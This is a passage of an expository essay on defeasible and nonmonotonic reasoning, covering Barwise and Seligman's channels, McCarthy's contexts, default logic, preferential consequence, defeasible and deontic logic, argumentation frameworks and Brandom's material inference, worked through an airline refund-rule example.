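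On Barwise and Seligman's account, the analysis has changed. They compare an analysis that leaves out flashlights with dead batteries to a finer one that includes them. Any constraint of the finer analysis also holds in the coarser one, which has fewer instances that could break it. But a constraint of the coarser analysis may fail in the finer one, so it isn't safe to apply "on, so lit" to a flashlight with a dead battery. People who decline to draw that conclusion are still using classical logic, but with a different "channel", Barwise and Seligman's name for an analysis of how the parts of a system are connected. They say people are "good at changing channels when exceptions arise".

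Reasoning from an instrument to the thing it measures involves the same unsafe step. An engineer at a nuclear reactor has to infer the state of the core from gauges and warning lights. The conclusions are guaranteed only if the core is connected to those gauges in the way the analysis assumes. The airline's agent is in the same position when it reasons from its booking record.

Withdrawing "the bulb is lit" therefore means moving from one logic to another. In the logic that allows all four states, "on" and "flat" yield "unlit", as we want. This logic is also better for finding faults, because "on" and "unlit" together yield "flat", whereas in the restricted logic they yield only a contradiction.

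But neither logic contains a rule for when to move. The restricted one derives a contradiction from "the battery is flat", which gives a kind of warning but doesn't settle what to give up. If the report comes from a battery tester that Judith has reason to distrust, she might do better to keep the restricted logic and ignore the report. And if nobody mentions the battery, there is no warning. Barwise and Seligman's *Logics and State Spaces* (1997), a chapter of the same book, sets out a correspondence between the smaller spaces inside a state space and the logics at least as strong as the original one. Our four states have sixteen subsets, any of which could serve as a background condition, and the reasoner has to choose among them. Barwise and Seligman thought it would be interesting to reinterpret existing non-monotonic logics as logics of changing channels, but they wrote in *Information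 Flow* that they had not attempted it.

Even the largest of these logics depends on a background condition, because the table has no state for a burnt-out bulb. Barwise and Seligman give the example of someone who describes the throw of two dice by a pair of numbers from 1 to 6. This person has already assumed that neither die has a seven on it, and will draw unsound conclusions if one does. If we add a fifth state for the burnt-out bulb, the inference "on and charged, so lit" fails too. The *qualification problem* is whether such additions ever end, and the defenders of a later view make it central to their case.

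### McCarthy's formal contexts

If reasoning involves moving between logics, one might want a language for describing the moves. McCarthy and Saša Buvač developed one in a paper for the collection that Aliseda and colleagues edited. Its basic formula is ist(c, p), which means that p is true in context c. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court justice" is true in the context of American legal history. Each such formula is itself asserted in some outer context.

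McCarthy and Buvač don't define what a context is. Some contexts are small theories that one could write out in full. Others, such as the context of a conversation, involve more shared assumptions than anyone could list, so a context can also name circumstances that nobody has spelled out.

A reasoner who has ist(c, p) can *enter* c and use p there as an ordinary sentence. After deriving q inside c, the reasoner can *leave* with ist(c, q). *Lifting rules* connect what is true in one context with what is true in another, and they can translate between different uses of a term. In one of the paper's examples, General Electric lists a jet engine at $3,600,000 without spare parts, while "price" in the Navy's database includes spare parts and a warranty. A lifting rule adds $5,000 for fan blades and $6,000 for the warranty, giving a Navy price of $3,611,000.

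The refund rule can illustrate a full derivation, modelled on the paper's own. Let *desk* be the context of the written policy, in which everyone takes the booking record for granted. In *desk*, the airline's two rules together imply that a customer who asks to cancel within 24 hours and has not flown gets a refund. Let *office* be a wider context, in which the staff can also talk about the record and the airport link.

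| Line | Context | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | desk | If she asked in time and has not flown, refund her. | policy |
| 2 | office | If she asked in time, then ist(desk, she asked in time). | lifting rule |
| 3 | office | If the record shows an unused ticket and the link is up, then ist(desk, she has not flown). | lifting rule |
| 4 | office | If ist(desk, refund her), then refund her. | lifting rule |
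| 5 | office | She asked in time, the record shows an unused ticket, and the link is up. | assumption |
| 6 | office | ist(desk, she asked in time) and ist(desk, she has not flown) | 2, 3, 5 |
| 7 | desk | She asked in time and has not flown. | 6, entering desk |
| 8 | desk | Refund her. | 1, 7 |
| 9 | office | ist(desk, refund her) | 8, leaving desk |
| 10 | office | Refund her. | 4, 9 |
| 11 | office | If she asked in time, the record shows an unused ticket, and the link is up, refund her. | 5 to 10, discharging 5 |

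The policy in line 1 is as short as the airline wrote it. The circumstance it relied on is now an explicit condition in line 11, and a program could check every step. This division of labour is attractive because the people who write refund policies don't have to think about data links.

However, the condition reached line 11 because whoever wrote line 3 included it. Without it, the derivation would still have gone through, and would have ended in the rule that paid the customer whose record was stale.

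McCarthy and Buvač discuss a similar case, in which one program plans which equipment to send and when, and another finds routes. A lifting rule combines their results into a plan to send a piece of equipment from Rome, an air base in New York state, via New York City to Frankfurt. The plan assumes that the best route will get the cargo there on time. Roboticists call assuming that things will go well a *kindness assumption*. If the delivery turns out to be urgent, the reasoner can switch to a second context, in which the plan holds only if the route is fast enough, and look up the flight schedules.

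The formalism makes this switch easy to express, but it doesn't specify when a program should make it. McCarthy and Buvač say that when and how a system should step outside its outermost context is "entirely an open subject". Sowa, in *Semantic Foundations of Contexts*, thinks theories of contexts and situations generally leave out the purpose for which an agent picks out one chunk of the world and ignores the rest. A cat, for example, pays far more attention to the sound of a can opener than to the conversation in the room. An airline that wants to avoid paying for flown tickets has a reason to attend to the link, but the eleven lines don't include that reason.

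McCarthy also did not think classical logic would be enough for the lifting. He had invented one of the early methods of non-monotonic reasoning, and he and Buvač wanted rules that carry a sentence from one context to another unless something about the case is abnormal. Some of the steps between contexts are therefore defeasible, although the steps inside each context can stay classical.

### Two ways to choose the background condition

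Bodanza and Tohmé take the choice of normal states from Dung's theory of argumentation, in which some arguments defeat others and a set of arguments is defensible if, roughly, it has an answer to every defeater. They consider three arguments about the flashlight:

- A: the bulb would be lit if you turned the switch on.
- B: it would not, because the batteries are not charged.
- C: it would, because I charged them yesterday.

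Argument B defeats argument A, and argument C defeats B. A state is now the set of arguments people have put forward in a possible debate, so there are eight states. The background condition, that A can be defended, holds in three of them: A alone, A with C, and all three together. The inference can be lost and regained as a debate goes on. A is defensible at first, stops being so when someone raises B, and becomes defensible again when someone answers with C.

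Relative to this condition, "B, so C" is a constraint, because C has come up wherever A is defensible and B has come up. It fails over all eight states, for instance where B is the only argument. The airline could sensibly audit a constraint of this sort. If anyone has objected that the link was down, a refund can stand only if there is an answer on file.

The embedding gives argumentation the ordinary kind of semantics that Bodanza and Tohmé think it lacks, but it supports the classical view less than it seems to. The local logic records what all the normal debates have in common, but it takes as given what makes a debate normal. That depends on which arguments defeat which and on what "defensible" means. Bodanza and Tohmé use four versions of that notion, some more credulous and some more sceptical, and each orders the background conditions differently.

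Cavedon tried to derive the choice from the regularities themselves. He found unacceptable transitivity in channel theory, which the flashlight can illustrate. Suppose that when Judith suspects a flat battery, she turns the switch on to test it. Then "if the battery is flat, the switch is on" fairly describes her habits, and "if the switch is on, the bulb is lit" fairly describes her flashlight. Chaining the two gives "if the battery is flat, the bulb is lit".

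This can't happen if the circumstance is stated. The second regularity becomes "if the switch is on and the battery is charged, the bulb is lit", and the chain yields "if the battery is flat and charged, the bulb is lit", which is true and harmless. In a classical proof, the conditions of each step carry through to the conclusion. This is probably the best practical argument for stating the circumstances.

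Cavedon's ordering of the regularities blocks the bad chain, so neither regularity has to mention the battery. To reason about particular things, he added a condition of *maximal normality*, under which the agent assumes that a thing is normal unless this conflicts with its other information. This condition supplies a rule for when to move. Judith keeps treating her battery as charged until she learns something that conflicts with that assumption.

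This approach gives up monotonicity. Cavedon shows that the resulting system in effect defines a *preferential* consequence relation, in which a conclusion has to hold only in the most normal cases, as in the Tweety example. Israel could reply that maximal normality is a policy for choosing premises, and that every proof from the chosen premises is still classical. Either description fits the system. But if the airline's agent follows the policy "assume that the link is up unless told otherwise", a classical proof that starts from "the link is up" doesn't include the step of adopting that premise.

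## The view that logic must let conclusions be withdrawn

The policy "assume that the link is up unless told otherwise" determines whether the airline's agent pays, so some logicians want such policies inside the logic, where anyone can inspect them. They hold that people follow rules as exact as those of mathematics when they withdraw a conclusion after learning more, and that a consequence relation should therefore be nonmonotonic.

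Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, argues for this view using the example of a man who usually goes to work by bus. As with the birds, a classical rule would need an exception for every obstacle, such as a strike. Antoniou thinks the real difficulty is using such a rule, because the man must check that none of the obstacles is present before he can conclude anything. If he spent all morning phoning news agencies and listening to the radio, he might miss his lecture and be fired. He needs a rule that lets him take the bus unless he knows of a reason not to.

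### Default logic

Raymond Reiter introduced default logic in 1980. A *default* has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A reasoner who has established the prerequisite may add the conclusion, as long as nothing established so far contradicts the justification. The traveller's default is "I have to go to work : I take the bus / I take the bus". Logicians call a default *normal* if its justification is the same as its conclusion, as it is here.

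A *default theory* consists of some facts and some defaults, and an *extension* is a stable set of conclusions that a reasoner reaches by applying the defaults as far as they go. Under Reiter's own definition, one has to guess an extension and then check it. Antoniou describes an equivalent step-by-step method:

1. Start with the facts and everything that follows from them classically.
2. Pick a default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justification the set does not contradict. Add its conclusion and whatever now follows, and write its justification on a separate list.
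3. Repeat until no further default applies.
4. Compare the final set with the list. If the set contradicts none of the listed justifications, it is an extension. Otherwise this order of steps has failed.

Here are the airline's two rules as normal defaults:

- d1: asked in time : refund / refund
- d2: flown part of the ticket : no refund / no refund

Suppose the customer asked in time and has flown the first leg. If we apply d1 first, the set contains "refund", which contradicts the justification of d2, so we cannot apply d2. If we apply d2 first, the set contains "no refund", so we cannot apply d1. The theory therefore has two extensions, one with a refund and one without.

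This is because we have left out the airline's ranking of r2 above r1. We can put it back by changing what d1 has to be consistent with:

- d1′: asked in time : refund and not partly flown / refund

The facts now contradict the justification of d1′, so only d2 applies, and the single extension contains "no refund".

Because "not partly flown" is in the justification, it only has to be consistent with what the agent knows, so a customer with no recorded flights still gets her refund. If it were in the prerequisite, the agent would have to establish that the customer has not flown, as it would with a classical premise. The airline could also add "the link is up" to the justification. A notice that the link is down would then block d1′, and for a customer with no recorded flights, neither "refund" nor "no refund" would follow, which is how an undercutting defeater should work. If no notice arrives,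 d1′ applies even while the link is down.

Some default theories have no extension. Suppose the airline adopts the rule "if nothing shows that a case is closed, treat it as closed". As a default, this has the justification "the case is open" and the conclusion "the case is not open". Applying the default contradicts its justification, but it can't be left unapplied either, because nothing else blocks it. A program that pays whenever "refund" is in every extension would then pay everybody, because there are no extensions and so none that lacks a refund.

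Reiter proved that a theory containing only normal defaults always has an extension, but d1′ is not normal. Antoniou reports two attitudes to theories that have no extension. One is that people who write nonsensical defaults should expect no answer, just as nobody blames a programming language for a mistake in a program. The other is that a logic should tolerate some errors, because when information comes from many sources it is hard to tell which one is at fault. Witold Łukaszewicz designed a variant of default logic that always yields at least one extension by taking back the step that caused the failure.

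### Rules for what normally follows

Default logic was one of several systems that researchers proposed around 1980. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, complained that the literature almost always characterised such systems by the one property they lack. They wanted to know which properties a relation of normal consequence should have. They write A |~ B for "if A, normally B", and begin with five rules:

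- *Reflexivity*: A |~ A.
- *Left logical equivalence*: if A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C.
- *Right weakening*: if B follows logically from A and C |~ A, then C |~ B.
- *Cut*: if (A and B) |~ C and A |~ B, then A |~ C.
- *Cautious monotonicity*: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then (A and B) |~ C.

Cut and cautious monotonicity together mean that learning something one already expected does not change one's conclusions. Suppose that customers who ask in time normally have unused tickets and normally get refunds. By cautious monotonicity, customers who ask in time and have unused tickets normally get refunds. The rule does not extend this conclusion to customers who have flown, as full monotonicity would, because customers who ask in time are not expected to have flown.

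Cut allows a safe form of chaining, in which the reasoner keeps the original premise at each step. The simpler rule of transitivity, which goes from A |~ B and B |~ C to A |~ C, is left out because it would bring back monotonicity. Reflexivity and right weakening give (A and B) |~ A, so if A |~ C, transitivity would give (A and B) |~ C for any B. Barwise, Perry and Cavedon all had trouble with chains of this kind.

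Cut fails if "normally" means "in more than half of cases", a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers. Suppose three quarters of vegans are environmentalists, two thirds of vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, and no other vegans avoid it. Then exactly half of all vegans avoid it (3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2), which is not more than half. Someone who accepts Cut holds that a plausible conclusion is as secure as the assumptions behind it, however long the chain of inference. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that one might reasonably reject this.

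They also describe models in which the rules hold. Each model has states of which some are more normal than others and, as with Tweety, A |~ B holds if B is true in all of the most normal states in which A is true. (An endless series of ever more normal states must not take the place of a most normal one.) Here is a small model for the airline, with the most normal state at the top:

| State | Asked in time? | Partly flown? | Refund? |
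|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | no | yes |
| s2 | yes | yes | no |
| s3 | yes | yes | yes |

A customer who asked in time normally gets a refund, because she gets one in s1, the most normal state in which she asked in time. If she has also flown, she normally doesn't, because the most normal state is then s2, where she gets no refund.

Kraus and colleagues add a sixth rule, *Or*, which says that if A |~ C and B |~ C, then (A or B) |~ C. They prove that a relation obeys all six rules exactly when some model of this kind defines it. The five rules without Or correspond to a looser kind of model, in which each state stands for a set of possibilities. With all six rules, an assertion of the form A |~ B can be proved from a set of others exactly when it holds in every model in which they all hold. Classical logic has the same match between derivation and truth, and this match is why the rules count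 as a proof theory for defaults.

Here is a proof that starts from two of the airline's defaults:

1. asked |~ refund (premise)
2. (asked and flown) |~ no refund (premise)
3. (asked and flown) |~ (not flown or no refund) (2, right weakening)
4. (asked and not flown) |~ (not flown or no refund) (reflexivity, right weakening)
5. asked |~ (not flown or no refund) (3, 4, Or, left logical equivalence)
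6. asked |~ (refund, and also not flown or no refund) (1, 5)
7. asked |~ not flown (6, right weakening)

Line 6 uses a rule, derivable from the first five, for joining two normal consequences of the same premise. Line 7 is the conclusion that customers who ask in time have normally not flown. Nobody told the airline this, but it follows from the airline's defaults.

Adding more defaults to lines 1 and 2 would never invalidate this proof. Monotonicity fails only on the left of the |~ sign, where "asked" and "asked and flown" have different normal consequences. So such a proof is as permanent as a classical one, although it proves a defeasible connection.

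However, line 2 covers only people who have flown *and* asked in time, whereas r2 covers everyone who has flown. Applied to r1 and r2 as the airline wrote them, the six rules yield no verdict on a customer who has done both. The notation cannot express the airline's ranking, so somebody has to work out the ranking's effect and write it in as line 2. Kraus and colleagues defend the lack of a verdict in such cases with an example in which teenagers are normally both poor and students, poor people are normally employed, and students normally are not. Nothing follows about whether teenagers normally have jobs, and Kraus and colleagues write that this weakness "seems to be exactly what we want".

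The rules' failure to settle cases with irrelevant details is harder to defend. From "asked |~ refund", they do not yield "(asked and paid by card) |~ refund", because in some models card payers are exceptional. Every real customer has some such detail on her record. Lehmann and Magidor proposed a stronger method, *rational closure*, which treats every case as normal as far as the defaults permit. It gives the card payer her refund, but it has an odd side effect. Suppose customers who ask in time also normally get a confirmation email. A customer who has flown is exceptional as regards refunds, so rational closure no longer supports the conclusion that she gets the email. Lehmann later proposed another method that restores this conclusion by minimizing violations of the defaults.

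### Defeasible logic

The philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic in the 1980s, and Antoniou, David Billington, Guido Governatori and Michael Maher later developed much of its proof theory. The logic had a working implementation from the beginning and can represent the airline's ranking.

A theory in this logic has facts, three kinds of rules, and a *superiority relation*, which ranks rules that conflict. *Strict* rules have no exceptions ("emus are birds"). *Defeasible* rules hold unless there is evidence against them ("birds fly"). *Defeater* rules can only block a conclusion ("if an animal is heavy, it may not be able to fly"). Being heavy is a reason to doubt that an animal flies, but it is not enough to show that it doesn't.

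Each line of a proof carries a tag. A line +Δq means q follows from the facts and strict rules alone, and −Δq means the proof has established that q does not. A line +∂q means q is defeasibly provable, and −∂q means the proof has established that it is not. *Contextual Deliberation of Cognitive Agents in Defeasible Logic*, by Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, states the conditions for these tags in a richer logic. Without that logic's additions, the conditions are as follows.

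A proof may contain +∂q if it already contains +Δq, or if all of these hold:

- It already contains −Δ(not q).
- Some strict or defeasible rule for q has only premises with the tag +∂.
- Every rule for "not q" either has a premise with the tag −∂, or is inferior to some rule for q whose premises all have the tag +∂.

The conditions for −∂q come from swapping "every" with "some", "and" with "or", and plus with minus. A proof may contain −∂q if it already contains −Δq, and if at least one of these holds:

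- It already contains +Δ(not q).
- Every strict or defeasible rule for q has a premise with the tag −∂.
- Some rule for "not q" has only premises with the tag +∂, and every rule for q that is superior to it has a premise with the tag −∂.

In the next case, the customer asked in time and has flown the first leg. Both of the airline's rules are defeasible, and r2 is superior to r1.

| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
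|---|---|---|
| 1 | +Δ flown | It is a fact. |
| 2 | +∂ flown | From line 1. |
| 3 | −Δ refund | It is not a fact, and no strict rule leads to it. |
| 4 | +∂ no refund | Line 3 excludes a strict proof of the opposite. r2 applies by line 2. The only rule for a refund is r1, which is inferior to r2. |
| 5 | −∂ refund | By lines 2 and 3, r2 applies and there is no strict proof of a refund. No rule for a refund is superior to r2. |

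If she has not flown any part of the ticket, the proof of "refund" needs the line "−∂ flown", which records the absence of evidence as an explicit step and removes r2 from consideration. That line is correct only until someone adds the boarding record, because it relies on no fact or rule in the theory supporting "flown". Unlike a classical proof, which depends only on the premises it cites, a proof in defeasible logic also depends on the absence of other relevant premises, so weakening fails.

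A proof can contain −∂q only if it meets the conditions for −∂q. Failing to find a proof of q is not enough. For example, if the only rule for q has q itself as its premise, no proof can contain either +∂q or −∂q.

Antoniou describes an air conditioner controller that Michael Covington designed using defeasible logic. Its rules were to run above 78 degrees, not to run between 78 and 81 if the line voltage was low, never to run within four minutes of switching off, and not to run if no other rule applied. At 79 degrees with low voltage, the first two rules conflict, and in classical logic a controller could derive anything from them. Covington ran the rules through a prover for different inputs and stored the answers as a table on a chip with 64 bytes of memory. His first version lacked the last rule, and the prover's output suggested that something was missing. A developer could test and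 tabulate an agent's tool-call rules in the same way if there are few enough combinations of conditions to list.

### Obligations and permissions

So far "refund" has been a conclusion like any other, but r1 is an instruction. An obligation to refund doesn't show that the agent has refunded, so a logic for instructions has to distinguish "the agent must refund" from "the agent refunds". *Deontic* logics, which deal with obligation and permission, do this. Dastani and colleagues use separate types of rule for beliefs, obligations, desires and intentions. If r1 is an obligation rule, the proof of its conclusion ends in "it is obligatory to refund".

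Their logic also provides for violations. One rule can list a first choice and a fallback, such as "refund within a week; failing that, refund with compensation". A proof can derive the obligation to compensate only after establishing that the week has passed without a refund. If the deadline and the compensation were separate obligations, the airline might appear to owe compensation from the start.

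The negative tags provide a weak form of permission. If a proof establishes that "do not refund" is not defeasibly provable as an obligation, the agent is not obliged to withhold the refund and, in that weak sense, may pay it. People often want a stronger, explicit permission, such as a clause that lets staff refund a partly flown ticket after a bereavement. A defeater rule is well suited to this because it can block the prohibition without creating a duty to pay. The difference matters for an agent because a policy with a gap gives weak permission for whatever its writers forgot to prohibit.

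Dastani and colleagues add *meta-rules*, whose conclusions are themselves rules. They note that one can often put a circumstance into a rule as an extra premise, as defenders of classical proof recommend, but that this may become a problem in complicated cases. With a meta-rule, an airline could write "while the link is down, r1 does not hold" and leave r1 as it is. (Researchers have also asked language models to translate legislation into defeasible deontic logic, with all the usual risks of translation.)

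### Arguments that attack each other

Bodanza and Tohmé chose the normal states of a local logic using a theory that Phan Minh Dung proposed in 1995. The theory ignores the contents of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. An *attack* can be a rebuttal or an undercut. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member, and *admissible* if it is conflict-free and attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. There may be several preferred extensions, each representing a position someone could defend.

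The *grounded extension* is more cautious and always unique. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and grows by adding any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set, until there are none left to add.

Suppose the agent has three arguments to consider:

- A: refund her, because she asked in time.
- B: do not refund her, because the record shows that she flew the first leg.
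- C: the record is no guide, because the gate staff scanned another passenger's boarding pass under her name.

C attacks B. If the airline has not ranked its rules, A and B attack each other. If r2 ranks higher, we can drop A's attack on B.

| Arguments in play | Attacks | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, no ranking | A on B, B on A | empty | {A} and {B} |
| A and B, r2 ranked higher | B on A | {B} | {B} |
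| A, B and C, r2 ranked higher | C on B, B on A | {A, C} | {A, C} |

In the bottom row, C restores the refund even though r2 still ranks above r1.

In this approach, someone first builds arguments and attacks from the rules, then works out which sets of arguments survive. Logicians have translated default logic and several other systems into this framework, which makes it convenient for comparing them. But building the attacks requires deciding what counts as one, as we did when we dropped A's attack on B.

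### Where the systems disagree

One dispute is about how to handle conflicts that no ranking resolves. A *credulous* reasoner accepts any conclusion that belongs to at least one extension, and a *sceptical* reasoner accepts only conclusions that belong to every extension. Antoniou thinks credulous reasoning suits a lawyer who wants to know whether a claim is arguable, and sceptical reasoning suits someone who needs definite advice about regulations. An agent that pays out money should presumably be sceptical. But given the unranked defaults d1 and d2, a sceptical agent concludes neither "refund" nor "no refund", so its designers still have to decide what it should do.

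Two sceptical systems can also give different answers. Suppose the gate scanner indicates that the customer boarded, while the crew's count indicates that her seat was empty. The airline has no rule about which to trust, but it still ranks r2 above r1.

In defeasible logic, "flown" is not provable because the evidence conflicts. The proof therefore contains the line "−∂ flown", which removes r2, and r1 then yields a refund. Default logic with d1′ and d2 gives two extensions, one in which she has flown and gets no refund, and one in which she has not flown and gets one. Since "refund" is not in both, a sceptical reasoner doesn't conclude it. The two logics differ in the same way on an example that Antoniou borrows from Benjamin Grosof, about whether Richard Nixon is anti-military. Logicians say that this version of defeasible logic *blocks* ambiguity, because doubt about one conclusion does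 not spread to the next, and that default logic *propagates* it. The airline's reasoning is correct in both logics, but it pays the refund only under defeasible logic.

Priorities cause similar trouble. The encyclopedia discusses a much-debated pattern of three rules, which the airline might encounter during a storm warning. From lowest to highest rank, they are:

- During a storm warning, open the rebooking desk.
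- During a storm warning, issue no refunds.
- If the rebooking desk is open, issue refunds.

When the warning arrives, the highest rule does not yet apply. A "greedy" method always applies the highest-ranked rule available, so it starts with "issue no refunds" and then opens the desk. By then "issue refunds" would produce a contradiction, so a lower rule has blocked the highest one. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter reject this result and would have the airline open the desk and issue refunds. The conditions of defeasible logic above, which compare only the two rules about refunds, give the same answer as Brewka and Eiter. Pollock's principle of the weakest link instead supports issuing no refunds, because a chain of reasoning ranks only as high as its lowest-ranked step, and the chain that leads to refunds includes the lowest rule of all. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub think the three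 rules are incoherent, while John Horty has argued that they make good sense as commands.

There is even disagreement about whether learning something one already believed should be harmless. Sceptical default logic breaks cautious monotonicity, as David Makinson showed with two defaults:

- nothing : p / p
- p or q : not p / not p

With no facts, the upper default gives p, and "p or q" follows. The lower default is then blocked, so the only extension contains p. If the reasoner is then told "p or q", which it already believed, the lower default can apply first and produce "not p". There are now two extensions and only one contains p, so a sceptical reasoner has to give p up. Kraus and colleagues would count this against default logic. Antoniou is less worried and prefers Schaub's proposal to record such intermediate results as new defaults, along with the assumptions behind them, because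 those results were never certain.

### Choosing a logic

A critic can object that these logicians still rely on judgement, now in choosing a logic. The proof that the customer gets no refund is exact, but whether to trust it depends on which logic is right, and nothing in any of these logics proves that. Antoniou accepts much of this, writing that "there is not a 'correct' default logic approach" and that the best choice depends on the problem. For Horty, the choice also depends on the consequences of error. Suppose one record puts the customer on the morning flight and another puts her on the afternoon flight instead. Either way she has flown, but each argument for that conclusion is open to attack. Horty thinks such conclusions are acceptable when the benefit of drawing them is large compared with the harm of being wrong, and that reasoners should avoid them when mistakes are serious.

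Defenders can reply that the choice is less arbitrary than it looks. Researchers have interpreted "if A, normally B" in terms of degrees of possibility, levels of surprise, and probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, often independently and for different reasons. All of them arrive at exactly the six rules that Kraus and colleagues gave. Most psychological experiments also find that people's reasoning fits these rules. Antoniou adds that several rival versions of default logic agree completely when all the defaults are normal.

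This is good evidence that defeasible reasoning has a common core with a proper proof theory. But the core is too weak for the airline. It doesn't settle the case of a customer to whom both r1 and r2 apply, and it can't establish that her payment method is irrelevant. The systems differ on the further inferences the airline needs, and the critic is right that someone has to make a choice there that no proof supports.

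Defenders also answer that someone has to make the choice anyway. An employee who sees the conflicting boarding evidence and pays has also let r1 stand because r2 was in doubt, and the next employee might do the opposite. With a stated logic, the airline makes that choice once for all such cases and can test it beforehand on cases where it already knows what outcome it wants. If the cost of a wrong refund makes the airline prefer not to pay while the boarding evidence conflicts, it has a reason to choose a logic that propagates ambiguity.

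## The view that good inferences come before any logic

An airline that chooses a defeasible logic relies on it to settle which conclusions the agent may draw. Some philosophers think no logic, monotonic or not, can settle this. On their view, the airline's staff already accept the step from "she asked within 24 hours" to "she is due a refund", and reject it for a customer who has flown. Logical words such as "if" and "not" come later and let people state which steps they accept.

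Wilfrid Sellars argued for this view in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom later built a theory of meaning on it. Both start from *material inferences*, which are good because of what their non-logical words mean. "It is raining, so the streets are wet" is a good inference, and "It is raining, so the streets are dry" is a bad one. The two have the same logical form, one simple sentence followed by another, so the form can't explain why the first is good.

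Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* develops two ideas from the work of Frege, Michael Dummett and Sellars. *Inferentialism* holds that a sentence means what it does because of what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. *Logical expressivism* holds that logical words serve to make these relations explicit. Horty (2026), reviewing *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* by Ulf Hlobil and Brandom, notes that other inferentialists usually work on mathematics, whereas Brandom is mainly concerned with empirical language. For Brandom, sentences get their meaning from a social practice in which people make claims, challenge them and give reasons. On this view, the inference "asked, so refund" gets its authority from the people who would accept or challenge it.

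### Why the conditional is not a missing premise

Someone who prefers the missing-premise reading will want to add the premise "If it is raining, the streets are wet". Brandom answers that a person who says this is endorsing the inference, not supplying a premise that it lacked. Lewis Carroll gave an older argument that premises alone are not enough for an inference. Someone who has "A" and "if A, then B" still has to take the step to "B", and if that step needed a premise too, the premises would never end. But Carroll's argument shows only that some steps need no further premise, and a classical logician can accept that and say that those steps are the formal ones.

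The philosopher Corfield, in *Brandom and material inference*, asks why Sellars and Brandom give up on hidden premises so quickly. Presumably they find it implausible that people hold countless premises such as "What is red all over is not green all over", one for every pair of colours. Corfield wonders whether this is a problem only for the kind of logic they had in mind. In a logic that can quantify over colours, the single premise that nothing is two different colours all over covers every pair.

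That works well for colours because the general premise has no exceptions. "Customers who ask in time get refunds" does have exceptions, and exceptions make a defeasible inference hard to restore. Brown (2026) explains in *A Category-Theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism* that a domain that fits into an ordinary logic gains weakening, which lets people carry its conclusions into new contexts, and cut, which lets them chain its inferences together. Brown argues that legal, ethical and medical reasoning may not have these properties, in which case a translation that supplies them gets the reasoning wrong.

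### A base for the refund rules

Hlobil and Brandom start their formal theory from a *material base*. It consists of some atomic sentences, which contain no logical words, and a relation of good implication between sets of them. They write Γ |~ Δ if it is incoherent to accept everything in Γ while rejecting everything in Δ. With one sentence on the right, this is an ordinary inference. With nothing on the right, it means that the sentences in Γ can't all be accepted together. (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor use the same sign for "if A, normally B", but here it need not obey their rules.)

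The relation |~ need not be monotonic or transitive. The only requirement is *containment*, which means that Γ |~ Δ holds whenever Γ and Δ share a sentence. In other words, nobody may both accept and reject the same sentence.

For the airline, take three atomic sentences: *asked* (she asked to cancel in time), *flown* (she has flown part of the ticket) and *refund* (she is due a refund). Apart from what containment requires, the base has three entries:

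- asked |~ refund
- flown, refund |~ (nothing)
- asked, flown, refund |~ (nothing)

The top entry is r1. The other two express r2. The base has no "not", so it can represent the rule that a flown ticket excludes a refund only by treating the two as incompatible. Without weakening, an incompatibility between *flown* and *refund* doesn't carry over to customers who also asked in time, so the airline needs both entries. The implication "asked, flown |~ refund" is not good because the base does not contain it.

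### Rules that run in both directions

Hlobil and Brandom add logical words with NMMS ("nonmonotonic multisuccedent" logic), a *sequent calculus*, which means that its rules operate on whole implications. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), the aim was to find definitions of the logical words that are as expressive as possible over the widest range of bases. The best candidate came from Daniel Scott Kaplan, who adapted reversible rules that Gentzen's student Ketonen had discovered.

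Four of the rules are enough for most of the refund example:

- Γ |~ (if A, then B), Δ holds exactly when Γ, A |~ B, Δ holds.
- Γ |~ (not A), Δ holds exactly when Γ, A |~ Δ holds.
- Γ, (not A) |~ Δ holds exactly when Γ |~ A, Δ holds.
- Γ, (A and B) |~ Δ holds exactly when Γ, A, B |~ Δ holds.

Each rule removes one logical word, so after finitely many steps only implications between atomic sentences remain, and anyone can look these up in the base.

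The rule for "or" on the left is less familiar. Γ, (A or B) |~ Δ holds exactly when three implications hold: from Γ and A to Δ, from Γ and B to Δ, and from Γ, A and B together to Δ. In classical logic, the third follows from either of the others by weakening, but here it is a separate requirement. Suppose a shop gives a discount for either of two vouchers but refuses it to customers who present both. Then "she has one voucher or the other" doesn't imply that she gets a discount, because she might have both.

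The expressivist needs the "exactly when" because it ensures that an implication between complex sentences gives definite information about the base. Brown points out that the rules for one kind of "and" in linear logic, a logic that limits how often a premise may be used, lack this feature. They allow "p and q, so p and q" to be derived from "p, so p" and "q, so q", or from "p and q together, so q" and the implication that has no premises and concludes p. Someone who learns only that the complex implication holds can't tell which of these pairs the base contains.

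Here is what the rules yield for the airline:

| Premises | Conclusion | What the base must contain | Derivable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | if asked, then refund | from *asked* to *refund* | yes |
| none | if asked and flown, then refund | from *asked* and *flown* to *refund* | no |
| flown | if asked, then refund | from *asked* and *flown* to *refund* | no |
| asked, flown | not refund | *asked*, *flown* and *refund* incompatible | yes |
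| asked | not flown | *asked* and *flown* incompatible | no |
| asked, not flown | refund | from *asked* to *refund* or *flown* | no |

The conditional "if asked, then refund" can be derived without premises, but not once *flown* is added as a premise. In classical logic, a sentence derivable without premises is a theorem, and people can use it whatever other premises they have. In NMMS, such a derivation shows only that an inference is good when nothing else is known.

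A conditional that someone *asserts* works differently. From the premises "asked", "flown" and "if asked, then refund", NMMS derives "refund", and the derivation needs only containment. So a manager who announces "If she asked in time, refund her" about a customer who has flown has committed the airline to refunding her. But the agent may not use the conditional it derived from no premises as a premise about this customer, because that would require combining two derivations by cut, and cut can fail in NMMS.

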